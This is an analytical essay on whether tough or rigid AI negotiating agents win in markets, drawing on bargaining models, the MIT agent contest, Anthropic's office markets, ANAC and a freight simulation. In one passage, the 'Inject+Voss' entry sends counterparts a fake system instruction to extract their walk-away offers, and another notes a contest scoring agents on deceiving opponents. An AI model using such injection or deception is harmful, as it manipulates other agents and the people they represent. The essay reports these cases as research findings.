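The ability to leave didn't reduce the total waste, because the students used it too often. In sessions with computer players, the demands that made a human counterpart leave at once averaged 65% of the pie. Accepting would have given them 35% on average, slightly more than leaving did. Pairs of students who could leave lost an average of 11% of the pie, more than four fifths of it because someone left. Those that reached a deal lost only 2%.

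Heggedal and colleagues attribute the walkouts to a dislike of getting less than the other player. An AI agent that compared offers only with its outside option would have accepted them, so less might be wasted when such agents negotiate with each other.

### When few vendors compete

Selection can produce the same refusals without any sense of fairness. In *Bargaining with incomplete information*, Konrad and Morath (2016) study take-it-or-leave-it offers in a small population. Responders come to reject offers that are better than their outside option, so proposers may offer more. They trade less often than players who care only about their own gain would. In the working paper, Konrad and Morath (2014) attribute this to the role of relative success in a small population, where a strategy can also gain an advantage by making a rival do worse.

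A related model, Konrad and Morath's *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), gives a formula for the effect. Two equally strong players can accept a given division of a prize or fight over it. Fighting is wasteful, and a player who cared only about its own gain would accept any share above a quarter. In a population of *n* players, selection raises the minimum to

(1/4) × *n* / (*n* − 1).

That is half the prize with two players, a third with four, and close to a quarter with many.

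The same reasoning gives a rule for when an agent should accept an offer. Suppose *n* vendors' agents compete for clients, and an impasse gives both sides nothing. An agent that accepts a share *a* gains *a* and gives 1 − *a* to one of its *n* − 1 rivals. Accepting improves its position relative to the average rival only if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1), which simplifies to *a* > 1/*n*. With five vendors, agents would refuse anything below 20% of the surplus. With three, they would refuse anything below a third, so a rigid demand for 0.7 would fail because it leaves the other agent only 0.3. Competition between a few vendors would therefore make agents less willing to accept small shares, which would cause the greediest demands to fail.

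A disagreement cost of *c* on each side lowers the minimum to (1 − *c*(*n* − 2))/*n*. With five vendors and a cost of a tenth of the surplus, the minimum drops from 20% to 14%. With two vendors, the cost makes no difference because it hurts both equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

All this assumes that the opposing agent competes for the same clients, but most vendors currently work for buyers. A buyer's agent that ruins a deal to hurt the seal maker doesn't improve its standing against other buyers' agents, so there is little reason to expect this kind of spite in procurement yet. It would become more plausible if the same few vendors served both buyers and sellers, and clients ranked them by results.

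### From second-hand goods to sole suppliers

Failed negotiations cost little in consumer haggling. When two agents fail to agree on the price of a used bicycle, each side loses the few dollars it would have gained from the deal, and the buyer and seller will probably never meet again. Both conditions favour rigid agents. But the buyer can find another bicycle, so a seller's agent that demands too much loses the sale, and it can gain only a little by holding out.

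Keil said companies used not to haggle over purchases below $50,000. These are probably similar, provided the buyer can still pay the list price after the talks fail. A software renewal is different, because failure does little harm until the old contract runs out, but after that the buyer's staff may lose a program they use every day. Losing the customer would hurt the seller too, but the seller knows the expiry date and can wait for it. One would therefore expect sellers' agents to be tough late in the talks, unless the buyer has a replacement ready.

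The pump maker's order is somewhere in the middle. A stoppage would cost the company $12,000 and it might lose a supplier, but it has a rival quote. It can tolerate an occasional impasse, though not one in every six negotiations. If the agent's vendor earned a share of the savings, the vendor would lose a fee in each impasse but pay nothing towards the cost of the stoppage.

A failed negotiation is especially expensive when only one company makes the part being bought. If an impasse cost each side five times the surplus, the stable share of rigid agents would be below 4%, and about one negotiation in 750 would fail. But the buyer has no rival quote to limit what the supplier asks, and the cost may fall almost entirely on the buyer. Selection would then favour a rigid agent for the supplier and a flexible one for the buyer. If the buyer is also the supplier's main customer, both have a lot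 to lose, and rigid agents should be rare on either side.

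## What tests show about toughness in AI negotiators

The argument that tough agents will take over assumes that toughness increases what an agent wins. A clean test would give identical agents different price limits, match each with a realistic mix of counterparts, and count every impasse as a loss. Most experiments have instead varied the wording of an agent's instructions, which changes its tone at least as much as the price at which it walks away. Programs with explicit rules for making concessions are closer to the models, but they have competed mainly in simulated markets.

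### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at MIT in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and long-outdated OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. They negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job offer covered several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. The organisers told every agent that it could walk away.

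GPT-4.5 then rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", with instructions to use extreme opening demands, ultimatums, invented deadlines and personal jabs, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. "Therapist 2.0", the friendly agent instructed to claim value, scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth. An entry that read only "Be the worst negotiator possible" scored 0 for both.

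An early version of the study, with about 120,000 negotiations, estimated the effect of each score. The table shows what changes if an agent that scores 0 on both scales rises to 100 on one of them. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| What the agent claims | Agent with 0 on both | Warmth at 100 | Dominance at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chair, all talks | 20.4 | +4.9 | +5.1 |
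| Price of a chair, closed deals only | 37.0 | −3.5 | +6.7 |
| Several terms, all talks | 1,199 | +259* | +29 |
| Several terms, closed deals only | 1,804 | −61* | +41* |

About a third of all talks ended without a deal. Going from no warmth to full warmth raised the chance of a deal from roughly 55% to 73%, so warmth helps across all talks even though warm agents get slightly worse terms in the deals they close.

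Dominance had practically no effect on the chance of a deal. In talks over several terms, it added about 2% to what an agent got from a closed deal. If an agent gets nothing from an impasse, losing fewer than two deals in every hundred talks would cancel that gain. When the agents haggled over the price of a chair, the estimated gains were much bigger, at 18% in closed deals and 25% over all talks, but results varied so widely that both could be due to chance. The data are therefore least clear for haggling over a single price, which is the situation the bargaining models describe.

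The final version, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations. In a 2025 draft that already used the larger data set, Vaccaro and colleagues report that dominance helps an agent claim value and has no other significant effect. They also warn that dominance raises the risk of an impasse. Walsh repeats the warning about "aggressive" agents in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

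The early figures suggest a way to reconcile the warning with the missing effect. People who call an agent aggressive usually mean that it is both dominant and cold, and the coldness seems to lose deals. By the estimates for the chair, an agent with the scores of "The Art of the Deal" would reach a deal 55% of the time, compared with 72% for one with the scores of "Therapist 2.0", which is nearly as dominant but warmer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that counterparts routinely walked away from the real "Art of the Deal", which had so many impasses that it struggled to claim value.

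Those walkouts suggest that some language-model agents didn't give in to rigid ones, much like the students in Oslo and Copenhagen, although the models assume that flexible agents do. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

### How much of this is toughness?

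The dominance score is a poor measure of toughness in the sense of holding out for more. The instructions for the agent "The Art of the Deal" mix extreme demands with insults and lies. They include "never settle", but they also quote Donald Trump on sometimes settling for less than he sought, so the agent wasn't clearly rigid. They also told it to exaggerate the competition to its counterpart, but that isn't valuation bias, because the agent didn't have to believe the exaggeration itself.

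The two scores together also explain very little of why some agents were much more successful than others. They account for 0.2% of the variation in what agents claimed for the chair, and 0.8% in talks over several terms.

A contest in which every agent meets every other has another drawback as a test of the premise, because the advantage of toughness depends on how common it is. Walsh writes that many participants expected a ruthless, hard-nosed bot to do best. If many of them built one, dominant agents would often have met each other. Once rigid agents had reached their stable share, a researcher would find that they earned the same as flexible agents, even though the first rigid agents had done very well.

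The dominance score seems to have measured a manner of speaking rather than a refusal to give way, so its small effect is probably not a sign of such a balance. In the example with a stable share of 40%, rigid agents close only 60% of their talks and take 0.7 of the surplus when they do, while flexible agents close all of theirs and average 0.42. Dominant agents in the contest closed about as many deals as the rest, and the deals they closed were at most somewhat better.

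The published estimates use only an agent's own scores, not its counterpart's, so they can't show whether dominant agents did better against yielding opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues have made the transcripts public, so somebody could check. Sorting the agents by how far they actually moved from their first offer would be even more useful.

The organisers awarded prizes based on the value agents claimed, the value both sides created, the impression agents left on their counterparts and the number of turns they needed. An entrant who wanted to win therefore had less reason to hold out than a purchasing department that cares only about price.

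Two of the most successful entries did well through preparation and information. NegoMate, the overall winner, had instructions to work through its goals, the importance of each term and its walk-away point before negotiating. These instructions gave it a firm limit but did not require a high one.

The agent "Inject+Voss" was among the best at claiming value. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Whenever a counterpart later proposed less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" This is an extreme form of flexibility, because the agent found out how far the other side would go and set its demand to match, whereas a rigid agent sets its demand without knowing that limit. It ranked in the bottom 12%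 for the impression it left on its counterparts.

### What people do

Research on human negotiators separates tone from demands more cleanly. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong and colleagues kept the first offer the same and changed only the wording. Buyers who wrote in a tough, firm style got better prices than buyers who wrote warmly, in a field experiment and in the laboratory, because firm wording drew better counteroffers. In the laboratory, sellers who dealt with firm buyers were no less satisfied than those who dealt with warm ones.

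So tone alone can change the price people agree on. The effect runs in the same direction as in the MIT tests, where warm agents did slightly worse in the deals they closed. Those warm agents still did better overall, because they reached an impasse less often.

*Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of studies of price negotiations. It defines a hard line as high demands and few or small concessions, which is much closer to the meaning of toughness in the models. Hard bargainers got better economic results, while soft bargainers left their counterparts feeling better. This is the best support for the premise, but it concerns people, most of them in experiments where they lost little beyond the deal itself if they failed to agree.

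### Aggressive instructions in Anthropic's markets

Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, tested instructions on agents that traded real belongings. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, the price they hoped for and the least they would accept. Anthropic later had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. An aggressive instruction didn't change the seller's minimum price and could only affect how the agent moved between the asking price and that minimum. The comparison therefore covers tone and the pace of concessions, not rigid demands.

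With the higher asking prices taken into account, aggressive sellers got about $0.95 more per item, and their items were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more. All three differences could be due to chance. The buyers' result is consistent with anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4, and a $3 saving would be larger than the one from having the stronger model. So the experiment didn't find a benefit from aggressive instructions, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

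Participants also chose their own instructions. Those who asked for a hard bargainer may have had better things to sell, or valued them more, so comparing them with other participants can overstate or understate the effect of hard bargaining.

Agents seem to have followed instructions about speaking style. One participant wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. When offered a folding bike for around $75, it said it was short of money, proposed $55 and settled for $65. The haggling was ordinary, and the persona made no obvious difference to it.

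The model, which Anthropic assigned at random, made a clearer difference. People with Opus 4.5 got better prices and completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku 4.5. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, although the two averages did not cover all the same items.

Some of this advantage may be toughness. In one version, Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. In the other, Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. This single comparison is weak evidence, but if stronger models generally open higher and concede less, clients who switch to them for their skill will also get tougher agents.

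### A survey of the clients

In a survey after the trading, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four parallel versions of the market. Participants ranked the four sets of results from best to worst and rated individual deals. They didn't yet know which version would count, or that the versions used different models. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

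Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to their ranking. People also rated their satisfaction with Opus deals about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance too. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides.

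It would go too far to conclude that clients can't tell a better agent from a worse one. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus before the difference counted as significant, and a real but moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. Participants were also ranking collections of objects. Somebody who got the snowboard they wanted in one version and a bag of ping-pong balls in the other would hardly care that the first agent had overpaid by $2. (One participant's agent did buy him a snowboard, exactly like the one he already owned.)

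The fairness ratings are more informative because they cover individual deals, where the price gaps could be large. For instance, Haiku sold a broken bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another version of the test.

### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and told Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and negotiated swaps. Anthropic also had each participant rank ten books to test how well the agents understood their clients' tastes. After a five-minute chat, agents ranked pairs of these books in the same order as their clients 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

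Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This removed one weakness of Project Deal, because the results no longer depended on what sort of person asks for an aggressive agent. Again, the model affected how an agent fared more than its instructions did.

A book swap leaves little room for toughness, though. No money changes hands, so an agent can't hold out for another $5, and its client gains mainly by getting a book they will enjoy. According to Anthropic, the trading itself went well, and the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their clients. An agent that is only somewhat better than chance at predicting which book its client prefers could hold out for the wrong one.

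### Programs that follow concession rules

Since 2010, computer scientists have run the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a contest between negotiating programs. The programs exchange formal offers without conversation, so tone plays no part. The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, gave up little until shortly before the deadline, when it conceded more.

A later program, Dave de Jonge's MiCRO, did even better with a simpler rule. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself, proposes the best first, and moves one step down the list only when the opponent has made a new offer. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of the contest without learning anything about its opponents. The paper attributes this to regularities in the contest's negotiation problems,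 so the rule might do less well elsewhere.

MiCRO concedes only as long as the other side does, a kind of toughness that the demand game leaves out. It soon stops if a rigid opponent keeps repeating one offer, so a vendor that sold a rigid agent into a market full of MiCRO agents would get mostly impasses. Fair agents provide the same protection against rigid ones in Ellingsen's model, but they need information about the size of the surplus to insist on half of it, while MiCRO needs only its own preferences. The drawback is that two agents that match each other step for step will tend to meet somewhere between their opening offers, so in a negotiation over price alone, the one that opens with the more demanding offer would do better.

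ANAC has meanwhile moved towards rewarding deception. The contest planned for 2027, described in its *Automated Negotiation League*, will score a program partly on the deal it makes and partly on how well it misleads its opponent.

### A market with rivals

In most of these contests, a deal is final once two agents agree, but a real seller can reach an agreement in principle and then lose the customer to a cheaper competitor. To study this, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, whose employer develops freight-negotiation software, built a simulated freight market with nine kinds of negotiating program. Each kind represented both shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers, who move them. The prices are made up, so the comparison between programs is more informative than the dollar amounts.

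Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, and each side has six turns per negotiation. Carriers can never raise their offers, and shippers can never lower theirs. Afterwards, each shipper ranks its agreed deals from lowest price to highest, and each carrier ranks its deals from highest to lowest. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers. A carrier left unmatched earns nothing, even if it agreed prices with every shipper.

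The table shows four of the nine programs acting for carriers. RL learned by trial and error, negotiating with one opponent at a time and earning a higher reward for a better price. ML2 learned to imitate another program's offers. OPT calculates which offer has the best expected result, given its estimate of what the shipper will accept. R follows a fixed schedule of shrinking concessions and, on its last turn, accepts anything above its minimum. The first figure in each cell is how often the carrier found a shipper. The second is its average earnings above the normal price for the route, counting a round without a shipper as zero.

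| Carrier's program | 7 carriers, 9 shippers | 9 carriers, 9 shippers | 9 carriers, 7 shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 84%, $142 | 62%, $90 | 16%, $41 |
| ML2 | 84%, $112 | 79%, $99 | 62%, $65 |
| OPT | 87%, $79 | 79%, $80 | 76%, $75 |
| R | 93%, −$19 | 93%, −$46 | 94%, −$62 |

RL beat all eight other programs when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it found a shipper in only 16% of rounds and fell to fifth place. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included no rival carriers, so RL had never lost a customer after agreeing a price. They don't say that it lost shippers by charging too much.

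Still, the matching rules make that explanation likely. A carrier normally goes without a shipper either because it failed to agree a price with anyone or because every shipper it agreed with preferred another carrier, one that agreed a lower price or the same price sooner. In both cases, RL was probably holding out for more than its rivals were. Its training would explain why, since it had never learned that a rival might undercut it.

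RL's higher earnings per matched deal when shippers were scarce are weak evidence that it had become greedier. Dividing average earnings by the match rate gives about $146 per matched deal in the balanced market and $255 in the scarce one. But a carrier isn't allowed to ask for more than 7.5% above the normal price for the route, and by the same division RL's matched deals in the scarce market averaged about 20% above it, so some shippers must have offered more than RL could ask for. In a round that the researchers traced, one shipper program opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and whoever it was facing accepted at once. The few deals RL still got probably came from similarly high offers.

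Among the nine carrier programs, those that earned more per matched deal generally found a shipper less often. The best level of toughness depended on the number of rivals. When there were too few carriers, the most demanding program did best. When there were too many, the best was OPT, which ranked in the middle on both earnings per deal and how often it found a shipper. R nearly always found a shipper but lost money in all three markets, because it kept agreeing to prices below the normal rate. These results roughly match the models of valuation bias, which predict that moderate toughness does better than either extreme, but the reason is different. In those models, an agent that asks for too much loses a deal that nobody else gets. Here a rival gets the deal, so no surplus is lost and the shipper may even be better off.

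The choice of strategy hardly mattered for the shippers' programs, which correspond to the buyers' agents that vendors mostly sell today. In the balanced market, eight of the nine programs earned between $1,039 and $1,125 per round, with no significant differences among them. When shippers had to compete for scarce carriers, none of the nine programs differed significantly from another. A buyer who switched vendors every quarter in such a market might still not learn which program was best.

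The programs also bargained from roughly correct beliefs. A shipper had only a noisy estimate of the normal price, but it was as likely to be too high as too low. An agent with valuation bias would be wrong in the same direction every time. Neither this tournament nor the MIT and Anthropic experiments deliberately included such an agent.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran a small extra market with nine language models, all of them old by the end of 2026. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with two of the best programs and won none. They won four comparisons with R, one of them through a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters that ran so slowly on the researchers' computer that it missed nearly every deadline. As a carrier, it found a shipper only 3% of the time, but it still did significantly better than R, because R lost $61 per round on average and a carrier without a deal loses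 nothing. Even an agent that never agrees to anything can look good against an opponent or a rival that gives too much away.

The researchers also trained a version of RL against rival carriers, with a penalty for every impasse and a smaller one for agreeing a price and then losing the shipper to a rival. This version, RL2, found a shipper in at least 92% of rounds in every market, but it earned only $29 to $36 a round. When it bargained for shippers, it opened at 94% of its limit. The researchers attribute its poor earnings to a flaw in its training. The input that tracks a program's other negotiations never changed, so RL2 couldn't learn when it was safe to ask for more.

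## How clients would judge and choose agents

Competition can spread tough agents only if clients see how their agents perform and switch to ones that do better. Whether clients gain from switching depends on what they judge agents by.

After a year with one vendor's agent, the pump maker could look at the prices in the deals the agent closed and at its *closing rate*, the proportion of talks that ended in a deal. It could also calculate the average gain over all negotiations, counting an impasse as zero, or as a loss if the pump line stopped. Speed is easy to record, but the effect on later dealings is harder to see because a supplier that stops quoting may never explain why.

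The client wants to know the average gain over all negotiations, including later business. To calculate it, the client must know its outside option for every contract, so it is easier to measure savings against the supplier's first quote. If the seal maker opens at $120,000 and settles at $104,000, the agent can report a saving of 13%, but the pump maker has gained only $6,000 because a rival had already quoted $110,000.

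### The closed-deals trap

In the market where rigid agents demand 0.7 of the surplus, rigid and flexible agents do equally well when 40% of agents are rigid, but their records look very different.

| | Rigid agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in closed deals | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Closing rate | 60% | 100% |
| Average gain over all talks | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On contracts like the pump maker's, the rigid agent gains $21,000 per closed deal and the flexible one $12,600, but both average $12,600 per negotiation, counting those that fail. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment with a similar tie, in which groups of people and groups of language models ended up with about the same total surplus. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more proposals rejected.

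Clients who compare only closed deals will keep switching to rigid agents even after 40% of agents are rigid. A rigid agent never closes for less than 0.70, so its average over closed deals stays at 0.70 however many negotiations fail. A flexible agent's average falls from 0.50 towards 0.30 as it meets more rigid counterparts. When 80% of agents are rigid, a rigid agent closes one negotiation in five and averages 0.14 over all of them, while a flexible agent averages 0.34. Clients who look only at closed deals compare 0.70 with 0.34 and keep switching until no flexible agents remain and every negotiation fails.

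A real market would stop before that, because a company that never closes a deal has no seals. But clients may notice some failures and miss others. Suppose they count a fraction *w* of their failed talks. When a share *p* of agents are rigid, a rigid agent then appears to average

0.7 × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *w* × *p*),

while a flexible agent, which has no failures to miss, averages 0.5 − 0.2*p* as before. Clients stop switching when the two figures are equal.

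| Failed talks that clients count | Share of rigid agents | Talks that fail | True average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Half | 64% | 41% | 0.30 |
| One in ten | 92% | 85% | 0.07 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Clients who miss half of the failures still stop the spread of rigid agents, but only once rigid agents make up 64% of the total. At that share, the two kinds of agent appear to clients to do equally well, although flexible agents actually average 0.37 and rigid ones 0.25.

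A crude rule about failures would work much better. If every client dismissed any agent that closed fewer than 80% of its talks, rigid agents couldn't hold more than 20% of the market. Only 4% of talks would fail, and clients would average 0.48, more than if they all measured their gains perfectly. Clients would need some discipline to keep to the rule, because when rigid agents hold 20% of the market, a rigid agent still earns 0.56 and a flexible one 0.46, so any single client would profit from relaxing it.

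Judging agents only by their closed deals also makes valuation bias look better than it is. In the earlier example with surpluses between 0 and 1, an accurate agent and one with a bias of 1/2 both average 0.141 over all talks against a counterpart with a bias of 1/4. In closed deals, the accurate agent averages 0.19 and the biased one 0.56, because the biased agent gets a bigger share of each deal and closes only deals with a large surplus. By this measure, more bias always looks better. The choice of measure had a milder effect in the MIT competition, where warm agents did slightly worse in closed deals but better over all talks.

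How many failed negotiations a client overlooks probably depends on the purchase. A client will notice if failed talks stop a pump line. But if talks over office chairs fail and the company pays the list price, the only record may be a log entry. Companies use negotiation agents most for small purchases like this.

### The figures buyers see

Walmart's figures are some of the most useful public ones because they include something close to a closing rate. According to Gizmodo's *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers*, which relays a 2023 Bloomberg report, a Walmart executive said the company had reached deals with 68% of suppliers through Pactum's software. The average saving was 3% on the contracts it negotiated. If the 3% covers only closed deals, and Walmart saved nothing on the rest, it saved about 2% across all the suppliers it approached. A rival agent that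 saved 4% on closed deals but closed only 45% of its talks would save 1.8% overall, yet it would look better to anyone who saw only the savings on closed deals.

Some of the other 32% of suppliers may have kept their old terms or settled with a human buyer later, so these cases were not necessarily impasses in which the surplus was lost. A failed negotiation therefore costs Walmart less than it does in the model, and is easier to forget.

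Vendors mostly advertise savings, volume and speed. In 2021 Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune that a client like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal the software negotiated (Kahn 2021, *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*). Walmart's own figure of 3% is near the bottom of that range, though the two measures may differ. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* now lists typical cost reductions of 1 to 7%. For the manufacturer Honeywell, it reports more than 2,500 negotiations and a 10% improvement in payment terms. It gives no closing rate, and the nearest figure is "80% supplier engagement" at Honeywell, which could mean only that 80% of suppliers took part.

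The press also reports on speed. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* describes deals that closed in days instead of weeks. A rigid agent could close deals quickly because it has little to discuss, unless counterparts hold out hoping it will give way.

Supplier surveys are the usual substitute for measuring how a negotiation affects later dealings. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. That is encouraging, but suppliers who gave up partway through the negotiation may have been less likely to answer. A teaching case on pilots at Walmart and Maersk, from Arizona State University's Thunderbird management school, reports cost savings and higher supplier engagement, but also difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

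Some clients worry about judging by price alone. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at Maersk, told Kahn that an auction on price can bring the lowest cost without the best overall value, because suppliers who would have given better service may drop out. In *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*, Gibson (2026) reported in December on a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, which found that the departments that got the most value from AI also tracked measures such as supplier experience and supplier-led innovation. The survey can't show that tracking these measures caused the better results. But if clients choose agents on these measures as well as price, an agent that squeezes its suppliers has less of an advantage.

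Executives in the survey also said AI delivered less value in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas. In a separate survey, Gartner (2026) found that most chief supply chain officers were unsure about the returns on their AI investments. A company that can't tell whether its AI pays off is unlikely to know which of two negotiating agents earns it more.

Researchers don't always count failures the same way either. *EmoDistill* (2026) calculates savings for successful negotiations only, but it also reports the success rate and counts unfinished talks as failures. Readers can multiply the two figures to approximate savings over all talks. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models ran a simulated business for a year and bought stock from suppliers. Of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal. This excludes the 10.9% of negotiations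 that a model opened and never returned to. Counting those as failures would raise the share without a deal from 0.6% to about 11%. A vendor could likewise improve its reported closing rate by leaving lost negotiations open.

The benchmark also shows that a first deal is a poor guide to later ones. Of the 18 models, 16 tended to pay more when they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again than they would have if the prices they negotiated had come in random order, so a client that judged these agents on their first purchases would have overrated them.

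### How many negotiations a comparison takes

Suppose a client does everything right and compares average gains over all talks. It still has to separate a real difference from luck. With 40% of agents rigid, a rigid agent gets 0.7 in 60% of its talks and nothing in the rest, so the variance of its results is

0.7² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.1176.

A flexible agent gets either 0.5 or 0.3, which gives a variance of only

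0.2² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0096.

Now suppose one agent's true average is higher by 0.02, which is $600 on a contract like the pump maker's. The client wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's *power*), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (its *significance level*). The standard formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for these two chances, gives the number of negotiations it needs with each agent:

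(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1176 + 0.0096) / 0.02² ≈ 2,500.

At one contract a quarter, the pump maker would need more than 600 years with each vendor.

One closed deal from each agent is enough to mislead a client into thinking the rigid agent is better, because every deal the rigid agent closes brings 0.70 and no flexible agent gets more than 0.50. A client that also looks for impasses is likely to see a warning sign fairly quickly, since a rigid agent has a 92% chance of at least one impasse within five negotiations.

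Large differences are also easier to detect. When only 10% of agents are rigid, the rigid agent's lead is 0.15, and a client could detect it after about 17 negotiations with each kind. The first clients of a rigid agent would learn of its advantage quickly, but the lead shrinks as the rigid share approaches its stable level. With 100 negotiations per agent, a client couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart while the rigid share was between about 23% and 60%. Selection on performance would then keep the share roughly within that range, where clients would choose on reputation, price or habit.

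A large procurement department could detect a much smaller difference between agents than the pump maker could. If Honeywell had split 2,500 negotiations evenly between two vendors, it could have detected a difference of about 0.028, or $850 on a $30,000 surplus. But this assumes that every contract has the same surplus. If surpluses range evenly from nothing to twice the average, and the rigid agent always demands 70%, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 5,600 negotiations with each agent.

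The department would also have to assign suppliers to the two agents at random, because otherwise one vendor might get the easier suppliers. Both agents would need the same instructions too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* separates three choices that a firm makes when it delegates: how capable a model it uses, which provider it buys from, and how it instructs the agent. A client that changes all three at once learns whether the new combination did better or worse, but not which change made the difference. Both agents must also stay the same throughout the test, which is hard to ensure when vendors keep updating their software.

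Public tests could help clients judge agents. The 18 models in *E-Commerce Bench* scored between about 0.60 and 0.81 for negotiation, on a scale where accepting the supplier's opening quote earns 0.50. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style. No pump maker could have learned this from its own purchases. However, results against a fixed set of simulated suppliers could be a poor guide to how a rigid agent would do against the mix of counterparts in a real market.

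Somebody who sells one car has no other result to compare with their own, so they may ask a friend who used a different agent. At the stable share, whichever of them used the rigid agent gets the better result 60% of the time, although both agents earn the same on average, because rigid agents usually win a little more and occasionally get nothing. If car sellers copied whoever did better in one such comparison, rigid agents would spread until they made up half the market, where a quarter of talks fail. If people whose cars didn't sell kept quiet about it, sellers would again be comparing only closed deals.

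A website that pooled thousands of car sales could correct this if it also counted the cars that never sold. Without such data, consumers may not notice much difference between agents. Participants in Anthropic's office market rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's.

### How people choose representatives

People have long hired others to bargain for them, and some researchers have measured whom they pick. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly divided money between themselves and a recipient. Some participants chose the split themselves, while others hired an agent to choose it. Those who hired agents picked ones who shared less. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

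Hamman and colleagues argue that people may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. An AI agent could serve the same purpose. A buyer who would feel awkward pressing a small supplier for another $5,000 off can tell the agent to "get the best price" and never read the transcript. This works less well if the buyer has to type in a ceiling of $89,000, because they have then plainly made the decision themselves.

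The experiment supports the third premise, as people did move to the agents that brought them more. But the recipient couldn't refuse, so an agent that kept everything never lost a deal, and the hirers had no reason to want a moderate one. The hirers also repeated the same simple task and could see exactly what they had earned, which is better feedback than most purchasing departments get. The result suggests that clients will choose greedy agents when greed can't lose them a deal, but the experiment didn't test how they would react to impasses.

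In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl collected data on 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The table gives the percentage of cases that the employer won.

| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
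|---|---|---|
| Employer without a lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer with a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Hiring a lawyer helped whether or not the other side had one. It raised the employer's chances of winning by 30 percentage points against a union without a lawyer and by 26 points against a union with one. When both sides hired lawyers, the effects roughly cancelled, and both sides had legal bills. The employer won 45% of those cases, compared with 41% when neither side had a lawyer, a difference that could be due to chance.

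The lawyers weren't randomly assigned, so part of the advantage may come from lawyers avoiding weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem in wage disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. The advantage was also still about 25 points for each side after they accounted for the offers.

Unlike a rigid agent, a lawyer remains useful when the other side has one too, and the use of lawyers kept rising. Both sides had one in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% between 1990 and 1995, and by the end each side was hiring one about 90% of the time. Hiring a lawyer is probably more like choosing a skilled AI agent than a rigid one. If a stronger model gets better prices against both weak and strong counterparts, every client has a reason to pay for it, even if prices end up where they began.

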